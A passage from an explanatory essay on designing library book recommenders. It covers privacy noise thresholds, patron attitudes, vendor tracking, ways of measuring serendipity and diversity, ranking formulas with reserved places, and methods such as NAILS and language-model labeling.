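The library also has to add noise to pairs that nobody borrowed, because otherwise a pair's appearance in the data would show that somebody had borrowed both books. A collection of 50,000 titles has about 1.25 billion pairs. To keep the expected number of false pairs to no more than one, the library would have to ignore every noisy count below about 405, so the pair with 12 borrowers would almost never appear. If the library considered only a million plausible pairs, such as books that share a subject heading, the cut-off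 would still be about 262.

Weakening the protection doesn't bring the rare pair above the cut-off either. With ε = 10, the scale falls to 2 and the cut-off for the whole collection falls to about 41, which is still above 12. One patron's loans could then make a result up to 22,000 times as likely.

Under the limit of 20 pairs per patron, the library would have to ignore nearly all the pairs from a patron who has borrowed 50 books, because 50 books form 1,225 pairs. Even seven books form 21. If the library counted all 1,225 pairs, the noise would have a scale of 1,225 and might obscure the count for even the popular pair. The values of ε also add up each time the library updates the lists. To keep the total for a year of monthly updates at 1, the library would need noise with a scale of 240 each time.

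Privacy protection favours popular books. Libraries try to keep their patrons' reading confidential and to help people find books that few others have borrowed. These aims conflict because the fewer people who borrowed a book, the more each recommendation based on those loans reveals about them. Opt-in histories, minimum counts and noise all first remove the pairs of books that few patrons have both borrowed.

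The library could ease the conflict by counting pairs of subjects instead of pairs of books. If 2,000 patrons borrowed something about beekeeping and something about wild flowers, the link between the subjects would still be detectable despite the noise. The library could then use descriptions to pick a suitable book, including one that nobody has borrowed. But it would no longer know that readers of a particular beekeeping book liked a particular book about flowers.

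### The Illinois recommender

The University of Illinois built a recommender that learned from subjects in this way, though without adding noise. Hahn and McDonald (2018) describe it in *Account-based recommenders in open discovery environments*. From July 2016, the system stored groups of items that people checked out together, without names. A machine learning program turned the items' subject headings into rules about which subjects went together. When a patron opened the recommendations page in the library's mobile app, the app compared the subjects of her current loans and favourites with these rules, searched for related subjects and suggested items that circulated heavily. This again favoured popular books, but not for privacy reasons. By mid-2017, the system had about 256,000 anonymized transactions and 132,000 rules.

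The researchers obtained ethics approval and permission from library administrators. They acknowledged that someone might re-identify patrons in the finished data set and planned to study how to prevent it. They also hoped to add patrons' departments, course registrations and CVs, which would make the suggestions more personal but would also make patrons easier to identify.

Hahn reports in *User Perspectives on Personalized Account-Based Recommender Systems* that the library also had to write a new privacy policy for the recommender. The university's general rules do not obviously cover such a service. According to the University of Illinois, anonymized library data may be used for research to improve library services, and the library does not share its data externally unless the law requires it. The recommender stored anonymous data for training, but it also had to read each patron's current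 loans to make suggestions.

### What patrons say they want

Patrons like the idea of recommendations, at least when no one mentions the data they require. Hahn and McDonald cite a Pew study in which more than 64 per cent of patrons were interested in a library service that suggested books, audiobooks and DVDs based on their preferences.

To learn on what terms people would accept such a service, Hahn interviewed nine Illinois students between February 2018 and February 2019, using printed screenshots of the recommender. Hahn later presented the results at the Coalition for Networked Information. Most students thought an academic library could reasonably offer recommendations based on popularity and subject, but they opposed mining their searches or sharing their information unless they had specifically opted in. One said, "I don't want automatic retention of anything." Nearly all wanted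 to know why the system had recommended an item, and one suggested that this openness could set a library apart from Amazon.

Some students wanted the library to remember more. One complained that keyword searches were too broad and that "the system should know me." Another said that a paper can take a year to write, so returning to earlier suggestions would help. Deleting everything would fail these students, but opt-in histories could serve both groups. The sample was nine volunteers who already used or wanted the app's account features, so it cannot show how common each view is. It does show that patrons may object to some uses of their data without rejecting recommendations.

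### Vendors and trackers

A library that limits its own data collection does little for patron privacy if the page around the recommender sends the same information elsewhere. Computers in Libraries' *Libraries Are Not Neutral* (2023) reported that almost all public and academic libraries used Google Analytics, which sends Google information about the user and the page each time someone opens one. Libraries can reduce the intrusion by setting it to anonymize IP addresses. Links to social networks can pass on a patron's search terms. The Meta Pixel, a piece of tracking code, can report every page she opens to Facebook and link it to her account if she is logged in. A patron who clicks on a suggested book about bankruptcy could reveal her interest to an outside company in these ways.

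Few libraries add advertising trackers on purpose, according to Computers in Libraries, but the code often arrives with other website software. Libraries can scan their sites for trackers with free tools such as Blacklight. Some libraries have bought marketing software themselves. In 2019, a Santa Cruz County grand jury examined the local library's use of the kind of data analytics that businesses use to market products. The grand jury called such tools a potential threat to patrons' privacy and trust.

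E-book vendors keep their own reading records, and some use patrons' past activity to suggest titles. Even after a library deletes its copy of a loan record, the vendor may still have one. Daignault and colleagues found that most state laws do not specify what vendors may do with such records. Missouri forbids disclosure by companies that maintain library records under contract, and Michigan treats anyone who works for a library under a written contract as its agent. The *2021 California Code* also bound private companies that stored patron records for a public agency. Connecticut allows disclosure to a library's "agents" without defining the word, so a vendor might claim to be one.

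Penalties are often small. In Montana, a patron can recover her actual losses or $100, whichever is greater, and according to the survey, this is unlikely to deter a large AI company. In most states, a library that wants a vendor to delete loan records must therefore require this in its contract and have a way to check that the vendor has complied.

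## Serendipity as something to measure and optimize

Open shelves lead patrons to books they were not looking for, and nobody has to record what they read. A designer who wants a recommender to produce such finds needs a way to tell a good find from a mere surprise.

### What people find at the shelves

*Serendipity dimensions and users' information behaviour in the physical library interface* (Björneborn, 2008) reports on ten months of observation in two Copenhagen public libraries. Two researchers interviewed 113 users, eleven of whom walked through the building and commented on what caught their attention. Fifty-six users had only pursued a goal, such as fetching a known title or checking a favourite shelf, 45 had pursued a goal and also found things they hadn't planned to look for, and 12 had only browsed. The researchers did not pick people at random, so these proportions may not hold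 for library users in general.

The study also identifies ten features of a library that affect chance finds. Many interviewees had noticed a book because its cover faced outwards on a tilted shelf. Mixing subjects also helps, as on a trolley of returned books, and so does a little disorder. One patron who wanted music by a Danish composer found sheet music by Bette Midler on the same shelf, where another user had probably misplaced it, and went on to look for her CDs.

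Interviews do not show how much borrowing results from browsing. McKay, Smith and Chang (2014), in *Lend me some sugar*, looked for evidence of browsing in the loan records of six academic libraries in Ohio. They compared the ten nearest neighbours of borrowed and unborrowed books, five on each side, and found significantly more loans among the neighbours of borrowed books.

In *Tyranny of Distance*, McKay, Buchanan and Chang (2015) tested whether catalogue searches could explain why pairs of books were borrowed on the same day. They built a search index from the titles and checked whether books borrowed on the same day also appeared together in the top ten results. They then credited each neighbouring loan to search or to the shelf, depending on which put the two books closer together. Across the six libraries, they credited 729 of these loans to the shelf and 360 to search.

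People seem to browse more when they have time. At Case Western Reserve University, neighbouring loans made up 14 per cent of all loans on Saturdays, the quietest day, and 7 per cent on Wednesdays, the busiest. Loans were also slightly more common at distances of about 50 to 70 and 100 to 120 books, probably because readers looked at the shelves above and below. People browsing may therefore see more than 200 books, far more than a page of search results shows.

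The records do not identify borrowers, so two classmates with the same reading list would look like one person browsing. The search test also covered only titles, so it missed searches by author. Browsing plausibly explains many of the loans, but the exact share is uncertain.

Shelves rarely lead people far from their subject. In four of the libraries, McKay and colleagues compared the shelf neighbours of borrowed books near a change of topic with those of borrowed books elsewhere. Borrowers took 9 of about 4,000 books in the first group and 59 of about 4,000 in the second. If a library shelves its fiction by genre, a horror reader will find more horror around *The Exorcist*, but will need a display or a trolley to come across *Dawn*. Height on a shelf also matters, much as position in a list does. *The highs and lows of physical browsing* followed about 21,000 books in an academic library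 for 2.25 years and found that people using books inside the building clearly preferred those at eye level.

### Carr's objection

Some librarians think chance finds get too much praise. Carr (2015), in *Serendipity in the Stacks*, argues that libraries design their catalogues and shelves to help people find what they are looking for. If a user searching for a misshelved book comes across another valuable one, even a better one, the result is still not what the user intended, and Carr takes this as a sign that the system may be faulty. John the Librarian's *Serendipitous Discovery* (2015), a blog post that welcomes the essay, suggests that such finds may be "a compensation mechanism for the failures of our search systems". On this view, celebrating them gives a library an excuse not to improve its search.

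Shelves also show only part of what a library offers. Davidson Archives and Special Collections' *browsing as problem* notes that people who browse Davidson's shelves miss more than 700,000 e-books.

Björneborn's interviews provide a good answer to part of the objection. Of the 45 people who added unplanned finds, 38 had also found what they came for, and better retrieval would not have made the extra books less welcome. Another 12 people had no particular goal, so no search could have matched their intentions more closely. The sociologist Andrew Abbott, whose work Carr discusses, argues that random elements within a highly ordered collection make browsing an unusually effective research method.

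Carr's argument is stronger when a library uses chance finds as evidence that it works well, because a chaotic catalogue might also produce plenty of them. A library that measures serendipity should therefore separately measure whether people find what they ask for, as the old fill rate did.

### A formula and its baseline

Researchers who build recommenders need a measure of serendipity that a computer can calculate. Most score usefulness and unexpectedness, so they also need a standard for what counts as expected.

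Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach (2010), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a second, deliberately simple recommender as that standard. Anything it would also have suggested counts as expected. If RS is the list under test and PM is the simple system's list, the unexpected items are

UNEXP = RS \ PM

which means everything in RS that is not in PM. The score is the share of these items that the user finds useful:

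serendipity = Σ u(i) / N

Here u(i) is 1 if the user finds unexpected item i useful and 0 if not, and N is the number of unexpected items.

Suppose a library recommends ten books to the horror reader: four bestsellers, five horror novels and *Dawn*. The baseline is the library's ten most borrowed titles, which include the four bestsellers. The other six recommended books are not in the baseline, and the reader finds *Dawn* and two of the horror novels useful. The formula gives 3/6 = 0.5. Dividing by all ten recommended books instead gives 0.3.

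The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the library compares the same ten books with its most borrowed horror novels, which include all five horror novels on the list, those novels become expected and the bestsellers, which she finds useless, become unexpected.

| Baseline | Unexpected books | Useful among them | Share of unexpected books | Share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most borrowed titles | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
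| Most borrowed horror novels | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Both lists together | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The reader and her list are the same in every row. With both baselines together, the original formula gives a perfect score to a list that contains one successful surprise and nine predictable books. Dividing by the length of the whole list avoids this, but a vendor could still raise its score by choosing a weak baseline, so a specification would have to fix the baseline in advance. A library could sensibly use the books a patron would probably have found without help, such as the popular titles in her usual genre.

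Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) list several other standards that researchers have used, including how unpopular an item is and how far it lies from the user's profile. Measuring distance from a profile requires a record of what the person has read, while a baseline of popular titles does not.

### Novelty, diversity and randomness

A book can be new to a reader without surprising her. Ge and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of a fan of action films. An action film he has not heard of is novel, but he might have discovered it himself. If action fans often like comedies, adding one to his recommendations makes them more diverse, though it may not surprise him. A documentary that he did not expect and turns out to enjoy is serendipitous.

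Diversity is a property of a list, while serendipity also depends on the reader. A list with one book from each of ten genres is diverse for everybody, but it is serendipitous only for someone who likes one of the unexpected books. *Wisdom of Crowds and Fine-Grained Learning for Serendipity Recommendations* (Fu, Niu and Yu, 2023) accordingly treats diversity as raising the chance of serendipity without guaranteeing it.

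Random selection produces many surprises. *Serendipitous Information Retrieval* reports that Grose and Line suggested in 1968 that libraries shelve their books at random to encourage novel browsing. Most random books from a large collection would be useless to a given reader, but a random choice within a field she likes is harder to beat. The user who tested LIBRA, for example, liked 31 per cent of the randomly chosen science books. If few of those books were on the baseline list, a random draw would have scored about 0.3, the same as the horror reader's list when divided by ten. A designer should therefore compare any serendipity score with that of a random draw from the same subject.

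### Asking people whether a find was serendipitous

The formula needs someone to judge usefulness, and only the user really knows whether a suggestion was a surprise, so several research groups have asked users directly. Researchers at GroupLens (2018) asked people on the film site MovieLens how serendipitous particular films had been, and published 2,150 answers. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Taobao Serendipity Dataset* comes from a survey on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. Its questions distinguish an "unexpected" item from a "pleasant surprise", so the answers can separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones.

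Fu and colleagues built a dataset called SerenLens from book reviews. They searched for phrases such as "stumbled on" and "by chance", then paid crowd workers to decide whether each review described the reviewer's own serendipitous experience. Two workers judged each review, and a third settled disagreements. The workers were necessary because the phrases often describe the plot. In one novel, for example, a murderer misses a toddler "purely by chance". In a review that did count, a reader with no interest in tennis downloaded a book about it by chance and could not put it down.

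Reviews have an advantage over surveys because people may take a while to realize that a find was valuable. But someone who stumbles on a dull book may never finish or review it, so the data probably miss many surprises that disappointed. The finds also don't have to come from a recommender. One reviewer discovered a book on a borrowed iPad, and another reviewer found one in a discount bookshop. SerenLens can help a model learn which books have pleasantly surprised which readers, but it can't show how often a system's suggestions pleasantly surprise people. Fu and colleagues found serendipity to be rare even in this large collection.

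Such studies are hard to compare because their questions differ. Kotkov (2018), in *Serendipity in Recommender Systems*, had to work with eight variants of the definition. ResQue, the questionnaire researchers use most often, has no question about serendipity. Its designers feared that users would confuse serendipity with novelty, so they recommended asking only about novelty. Answers to that question cannot distinguish a welcome discovery from an unfamiliar book that the reader dislikes.

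Binst and Smets (2026) offer a replacement in *The Serendiptionnaire*. They define serendipity as a fortuitous encounter with content that is both refreshing and enriching, and they write separate questions for different ways of meeting each condition. Someone studying taste-broadening could ask people whether they came across something different from their typical preferences and whether it sparked their interest. Someone studying hard-to-find books could ask about a "hidden gem". The first kind of question would fit Weinberger's second suggestion, while the second would better fit the needs of a researcher looking for an obscure monograph.

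The researchers tested the wording in 27 interviews with people who had just used services such as Instagram, YouTube and Spotify. The most persistent misunderstanding was about intention. Someone who opened an app to be entertained might say that a funny video was what she had been looking for, although she had no particular video in mind. Library patrons who come to browse could make the same mistake. The interviews made the questions easier to understand, but they don't show that patrons with high scores read better books.

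### Language models as judges and suppliers

Surveys are expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models in place of survey respondents. In *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Kang, Zhao and Chen (2025) gave models a user's recent history and a recommended item, had them rate the item's serendipity from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with people's answers from the Taobao and MovieLens surveys.

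The models did better than the usual formulas, but neither did well. The best formula's correlation with people's answers was 0.05 on Taobao and 0.06 on MovieLens. GPT-4 reached 0.12 and 0.15 after seeing five examples. Averaging several models and adding further data raised the correlation to 0.20 and 0.22.

Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Kang and colleagues also chose the best combinations after trying many on the same data, which tends to inflate the result. On the other hand, newer models have since surpassed the GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 models they used, and individual survey answers are too erratic for any judge to match perfectly. The MovieLens score also averages three answers about unexpectedness and does not measure whether the surprise was useful.

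On Taobao, the model improved most when it received the user's score on a curiosity questionnaire. Curious people are more willing to explore items that seem less relevant, so the same suggestion may delight one person and annoy another. To get this improvement, a library would have to keep a psychological profile of each patron, which is hard to reconcile with its reasons for deleting loan records.

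*A Universal Framework for Offline Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) also uses language models as judges. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses a language model to find surprising recommendations by building a changing network of linked concepts for each user. If similar models both choose and judge the books, they may rate the same books as surprising, and their agreement would be poor evidence that readers were surprised.

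### What happens when a system maximizes surprise

Many researchers define serendipity as a weighted sum of relevance R and unexpectedness U:

serendipity = λR + (1 − λ)U

One flaw in such a sum is that an item can score well by being surprising even if it is of little use. Suppose *Dawn* has a relevance of 0.6 and an unexpectedness of 0.4 for the horror reader, and a tax manual has 0.05 and 1. If λ is 0.7, *Dawn* scores higher, at 0.54 to 0.34. If the designer lowers λ to 0.5 to encourage discovery, the tax manual scores higher, at 0.53 to 0.50.

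Kang and colleagues also tested RU/(R + U), which is low whenever R or U is low. It gives *Dawn* 0.24 and the tax manual 0.05. This prevents the worst mistakes, but the formula's correlation with people's answers was only about 0.04 on Taobao and 0.03 on MovieLens. A system that maximized it would mostly be maximizing something other than what people experience as serendipity.

Useless surprises can also make users lose trust in a recommender. Ge and colleagues warn that people may stop following its suggestions altogether, and they propose putting surprising items in a separate list or explaining why they were recommended. A separate list works as a constraint and leaves the main list unchanged.

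Serendipity does not necessarily set a library apart from a commercial platform either, since an occasional delightful find may keep someone scrolling through dull posts. Fu and colleagues write that researchers brought the idea into recommender systems in the early 2000s to improve engagement and satisfaction. Duricic, Kowald and colleagues likewise write in *Beyond-accuracy* that serendipity can strongly influence engagement.

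The choice of measure can make this worse. Suppose a feed produces one good find per hundred posts and a library page produces two among ten books. Someone who scrolls through 300 posts makes three finds, so the feed scores higher on finds per session, and its operator can raise that score by keeping people longer. But the library page scores twenty times higher on finds per item shown. A library that wants serendipity without the scrolling should measure finds per item shown and leave session length out of its objective.

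### Whether designed serendipity is the same thing

A planned find can still be serendipitous, because a book can be unexpected for the reader even if a librarian or a program expected her to like it. Librarians already plan their shelves and displays, and some want to plan more. *Designing Collections for Collisions* (2015), ALA's announcement of a talk by the librarian Steven Bell, gives the aim as designing libraries with "engineered serendipity in mind".

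Binst and Smets resolve the apparent paradox by separating the purpose of a design, the opportunities it creates and what the user experiences. A designer can create opportunities for discovery, but they lead to one only if the reader is open to something new. Horace Walpole, who coined the word "serendipity" in 1754, also credited such discoveries to "accidents and sagacity".

At a library shelf, a reader looks over a couple of hundred books and picks one. A recommender does most of the picking before she sees anything, often based on her past behaviour. Carr suggests that people who feel a platform is thinking for them may see its surprises as manipulation. *Exploring Serendipity in Information Seeking for Digital Collections* (Shashwat, 2026) found mixed feelings about AI features of this kind.

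Some designs leave readers to find more for themselves. An app at the University of Illinois used Bluetooth beacons to locate users in the undergraduate library, then suggested popular books from nearby shelves, along with e-books and databases that weren't on the shelves. In *The Bibliotelemetry of Information and Environment*, Hahn (2018) counted 431 requests for recommendations in a year. The app needed the user's location rather than her reading history, but favoring popular books removed part of what browsing offers. *RecField* (2026) places film recommendations within a spatial arrangement of films, so that users can come across them while exploring.

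McKay and colleagues suggest that digital libraries could rearrange their shelves in ways physical libraries cannot, bringing together related books that the classification separates. A library could place *Dawn* beside *The Exorcist* on a virtual shelf of chilling novels while also keeping it under science fiction, and it would not need reading histories to do this. A horror reader would still have to notice *Dawn* and decide to open it.

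## Putting the requirements into one ranking rule

A library that wants relevant suggestions, some surprises and firm limits on both must combine them in three steps, and the order matters. It first decides what data the system may use, then rules out every list of suggestions that breaks a constraint, and finally picks the best of those that remain.

The choice of permitted data comes first because no later step can undo a breach of privacy. If a vendor trains its model on loan histories that the library promised to delete, the library cannot repair the breach by changing the finished list. The permitted data also affect every later step, since a model that uses only book descriptions and anonymous catalogue sessions will score a book's relevance differently from one that uses each patron's reading history.

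Some constraints restrict the score. For example, a publisher's payment or an author's politics must not affect it. Others restrict the list, such as a rule that reserves a place for a book few people have borrowed.

### Six titles and three places

Suppose the horror reader's page has three places, and candidate generation has found six titles. A, B and C are horror novels, and D, E and F belong to other genres. Each title has a relevance r, the estimated chance that she will find it worth reading, and an unexpectedness u, which is 0 for a book she would have found anyway and rises towards 1. The figures are invented. The library scores each title with

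score = r + λ·r·u

where λ sets how much the library values surprise. Because the formula multiplies u by r, a surprising book that is useless to the reader gains almost nothing. The tax manual that beat *Dawn* in a weighted sum would score only 0.10 at λ = 1.

| Title | r | u | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
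| D | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

At λ = 0 the reader sees A, B and C. This would be the engagement list if the library had used the predicted chance of a click as r. At λ = 1 she sees D, E and A, and total relevance falls by about a fifth.

Now suppose the library reserves one of the three places for a title that few patrons have borrowed, and only F qualifies. Of the 20 ways to choose three titles out of six, ten include F, and the system picks the highest-scoring of those ten.

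| λ | Reserved place | List | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | A, B, C | 2.55 |
| 0 | Yes | A, B, F | 2.05 |
| 1 | No | D, E, A | 2.05 |
| 1 | Yes | D, E, F | 1.45 |

The reserved place lowers relevance by 0.50 at λ = 0, where F replaces C, and by 0.60 at λ = 1, where F replaces A. The library's own score, however, falls less at λ = 1 (0.33 instead of 0.50), because F's unexpectedness raises it. A library that reports the loss from a constraint should therefore state which measure it used.

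### Why a reserved place differs from a bonus

Raising λ instead would put F on the page only once λ exceeds about 2.6, and by then A, B and C have all disappeared. No value of λ produces the list A, B, F, whereas the constraint can add one neglected book without changing the other two places.

A separate bonus for little-borrowed books comes closer. At λ = 0, any bonus above 0.50 puts F ahead of C. But like the bonus for *Dawn*, it fails for any patron whose other titles are relevant enough. The constraint works for every patron, but it would show F even to someone for whom its relevance was only 0.02, whereas the bonus would sensibly leave it out. To prevent this, the library could require a minimum relevance of, say, 0.2 and open the reserved place to other books when no little-borrowed title qualifies.

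Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) faced a similar choice in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, where they designed a feed that ranks posts by the values they express. They considered a strict order of priority, in which a higher value always takes precedence over a lower one, but chose weights instead. If a user gives "tradition" a weight of 1 and "personal security" a weight of 0.25, a post must express security four times as strongly as another expresses tradition to rank equally with it. Weights suit tastes, which people do trade against each other, but not a promise of confidentiality, because a weight implies that a large enough gain in relevance would justify breaking the promise.

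### The numbers that no code supplies

None of the librarians' codes specifies λ, the size of the reserved share or how to estimate r. In the example, a λ of 0.5 gives A, B and C, the same list as giving surprise no weight, while any value from 0.7 to 1.2 gives A, D and E. A library could therefore announce that it rewards serendipity, set λ to 0.5 and leave this list unchanged. Publishing the lists with and without λ is more informative than publishing its value.

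The size of the reserved share is just as unsettled. One place in three is more than Weinberger's one in five, and neither figure is based on evidence about how many unfamiliar books a reader will tolerate.

The formula also assumes that, at a given relevance, more surprise is always better. Muhlenbach (2020), in *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems*, describes a French music service that libraries, among others, pay for on their members' behalf. Its "optimal diversity function", by contrast, is highest for music moderately different from what the listener knows and falls as the music gets more distant. A fan of trip hop might get dub or acid house, but not hard rock. The system moves closer to her usual music if she dislikes the suggestions, and further away if she likes bold ones, so each listener's reactions replace λ. However, the service has to record those reactions, and it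 will eventually stop suggesting unfamiliar music to a listener who always rejects it.

### Asking readers or observing them

The way a library estimates r can change the list as much as λ does. Suppose the figures in the example come from loan records. C has 0.80 because horror readers reliably borrow the next book in a series, and E has 0.55 because they seldom borrow science fiction. When a readers' advisor asks the patron what she wants, she says she is tired of the series and would like something chilling with strong characters. If her answer changes r to 0.50 for C and 0.82 for E, the list becomes A, B and E even at λ = 0.

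*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) compares three sources of evidence: behaviour, surveys and human annotation. Behaviour is by far the most plentiful, but it can mislead systematically. If older people read more slowly, for example, a system that measures time spent on a page will overestimate how satisfied they are. In surveys, people answer the question directly, but the wording affects their answers, and they tend to give answers that others would approve of. A patron might tell a library that she wants more literary fiction but keep borrowing thrillers.

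Annotation draws on people's judgement of the items. Editors at Sweden's public broadcaster, for example, rate each story for importance, public service value and how long it will stay relevant. A librarian who records that a novel is chilling does something similar, and needs no data about patrons.

The Dutch public broadcaster in *Diversity of What?* asks users in a daily survey to rate programmes they recently watched, for example on whether several perspectives were present. It combines the answers into a "public value score" and balances that score against each viewer's predicted interest.

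People can give different answers about their values depending on how they are asked. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had 47 participants fill in a 57-item questionnaire about their personal values and also set 19 sliders, one for each value they might want more or less of in their feed. The average correlation between the two was 0.39, so what people wanted to see only partly matched what they said mattered to them. Readers' advisors ask what someone feels like reading now, a narrower question that the reader can probably answer more reliably.

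An advisor's questions also suit a strict privacy rule, because the library can discard the answers once it has made the list. But few people will fill in a form on every visit, so the library needs a default for everyone else, such as a list of titles similar to the one on the screen.

### Turning values into metrics

Stray and colleagues also compiled a catalogue of values for recommenders, ranging from privacy and agency to tradition and history, with example measures and design changes for each. They merged four earlier lists, added ideas from several ethical traditions, and had about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society groups rate and discuss the result. They did not put the values in a general order of importance or intend the catalogue to be universal.

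Stray and colleagues use political diversity in a news service to show how a value can be turned into a metric. Human raters judge whether sets of articles include constructive contributions from several perspectives. A model learns to predict those judgements, and the system uses its predictions when ordering articles. After testing, the company sets "guardrails", numerical limits on how far any later change may reduce diversity. The plan depends on the assumptions that the current lists lack diversity and that more of it would make readers more tolerant. Stray and colleagues call the evidence for both mixed. A library that reserves a place for F relies on a similar assumption if it expects patrons who see the book to read it.

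Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in *RADio*, offer a general way to measure diversity in news recommendations. They compare the mix of some feature in a list, Q, with its mix in a chosen context, P. The context might be everything available, the user's reading history or the lists that other users see. An item in first place counts fully, one in second place counts half, one in third place counts a third, and so on. The difference between the two mixes is

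D(P, Q) = √[H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2]

Here M is the average of P and Q, and H is entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), which is higher when a mix is spread more evenly. D is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

In the example, half of the six available titles are horror. The list D, E, A has its one horror novel in third place, with 18 per cent of the weight, and scores 0.29. The list A, B, F gives horror 82 per cent of the weight and also scores 0.29. The lists A, B, C and D, E, F both score 0.56, although the first is all horror and the second has none. The measure shows how far a list is from the context but not in which direction, so somebody has to choose the feature, the context and whether a high score is good.

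Vrijenhoek and colleagues connect these choices to theories of democracy. In the liberal model, users know what is best for them, so the topics should stay close to what each person has read. In the critical model, news should challenge the status quo, so its viewpoints should differ from the most common ones. The liberal model resembles the preference satisfaction theory that Lawrence found in readers' advisory.

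They used MSN News data to test the metrics on four neural recommenders, a list of the most popular articles and a random selection. The random selection diverged most on every measure. For mentions of political figures and parties, it scored 0.26, while the others scored between 0.12 and 0.14. A system that only maximized divergence might therefore do little better than pick articles at random.

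Some of the features were also crude. The researchers counted a person in the news as a "minority voice" if the software could not link them to a Wikipedia page. They call this method largely oversimplified. It would count an obscure local official from the majority as a minority voice and leave out a famous writer from a minority.

### What archivists and Dutch broadcasters disagreed about

A metric is easier to defend if the people who work with the collection agree on what it should measure. In *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025) tested this for Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 685,000 medieval charters. They count 36 values in Stray and colleagues' catalogue and note that many have no established measure. In March 2025 they held five hour-long focus groups with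 25 experts, including archivists, developers, researchers and publishers.

The groups strongly rejected ranking by popularity. One participant asked, "Why do I care if the charter is trending or not?" Another thought that a document nobody had looked at for 150 years was a promising place to find a research question. However, a member of the group that runs such systems suggested that newcomers might benefit most from seeing popular items.

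Participants disagreed about serendipity. One researcher wanted only charters with specific features and no interesting extras, while another thought researchers needed constant challenge to keep them from pursuing a wrong idea. In the formula, the first view corresponds to a λ at or near zero and the second to a higher λ. Participants also disagreed about whether to represent all collections equally or give high-quality documents more prominence.

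Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues used these discussions to suggest what metrics could measure, such as how evenly recommendations cover the contributing archives and whether recommended documents end up in published research, but these suggestions are not yet formulas. The participants were experts with ties to the archive, so people choosing a novel may not share their dislike of popularity.

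*Diversity of What?* found even less agreement about diversity. The researchers interviewed six people at the Dutch broadcaster, four at the national library and two at a news organization between December 2022 and March 2023. They asked each to choose a diverse set of five items from fifteen. Most varied the topic or genre, but their other methods differed. One library employee picked five books that were all about LGBTQ lives but came from different cultures and periods. Another wanted readers to recognize themselves in authors and characters, and a third wanted to show them a broader range of what was available.

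Library staff also disagreed about quality. Some would accept a patron who read only comics and manga, while others wanted to push such readers towards more highbrow books. Interviewees often said that a list should be "diverse enough", but judging this requires a standard, such as the make-up of the population, and choosing one is a value judgement. The researchers think a common definition of diversity is unlikely and recommend that each organization explain what it means by the term in its system.

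Because of these disagreements, a library may have to revisit the first step of the specification. One library interviewee noted that a system that broadens readers' horizons or reflects their backgrounds may need sensitive data about them. A library that has already ruled out such data can measure diversity only from the books.

### NAILS, a method that shifts the overall mix

Once an organization has chosen a target, it needs a way to reach it. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, propose a method called NAILS, which changes the mix of categories that a recommender favours without retraining it. It works as follows:

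1. The existing model estimates the probability that a user will choose each item.
2. The operator labels every item with a category and averages the model's estimates over all users, which gives each category's current share.
3. The operator chooses a target share for each category.
4. For each item, the system multiplies the user's probability by the category's target share divided by its current share.
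5. The system rescales the results so that each user's probabilities add up to 1.
6. It mixes the new probabilities with the old ones, using a weight between 0 (no change) and 1 (full correction).

In the library example, the relevance figures add up to 4, so dividing each by 4 turns them into probabilities, with 7.5 per cent for F and 20 per cent for C. Suppose little-borrowed books have a 10 per cent share across all patrons and the library wants 20 per cent. NAILS doubles F's probability and multiplies the others by 0.8/0.9. After rescaling, F has about 15 per cent and C about 18 per cent. F overtakes D and E, but the page still shows A, B and C. The target would have to reach about 23 per cent before F replaced C. NAILS can therefore favour a kind of book but, unlike the reserved slot, does not guarantee it a place.

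Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, with more than a million users and 125,000 articles. One target was the mix of categories in the pools of articles that editors had prepared, and the other gave every category an equal share. They compared NAILS with CaliRec, an older method that builds each list item by item to match the target.

CaliRec matched the editors' targets far more closely than NAILS did in individual readers' lists. On a scale where zero is a perfect match, CaliRec reduced the average gap between a reader's list and the editors' mix from 3.80 to 0.50, while the version of NAILS that always shows the highest-scoring articles reduced it only to 3.42. But NAILS is designed to match the mix across all readers, and by that measure it came closer than CaliRec to the editors' target. A library that used NAILS could meet its overall target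 for little-borrowed books while some patrons saw none of them.

A stronger correction did not always help. With equal shares as the target, the gap for the same version of NAILS fell from 4.87 to 3.16 at a mixing weight of 0.3, then rose to 4.03 near full strength. The share of available articles that appeared in anyone's top ten also fell, from 88 to 74 per cent. A few articles from rare categories may have filled many of the lists.

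To see how much accuracy was lost, Kruse and colleagues measured how well the system still ranked articles that users had clicked above those they had not. Moving towards the editors' mix slightly improved this ranking, while moving towards equal shares generally made it worse. This is encouraging for libraries, whose staff already select the collection, but the result comes from recorded clicks, and the researchers have yet to test the method's long-term effects on live readers.

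### Language models that rank by written principles

NAILS needs a label for every item. A language model can supply labels from a written definition, so it could also be given a librarians' code and asked to rank items by it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tried a version of this with 19 values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified, including caring, achievement and tradition. GPT-4o used the values' definitions to score each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The system multiplied these scores by the user's weights, which ran from −1 to 1, and ranked the posts by the total.

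The model's labels were about as good as a single human rater's. Its scores differed from the human raters' consensus by an average of 0.95 points, while a single rater's differed from the consensus of the others by 1.07.

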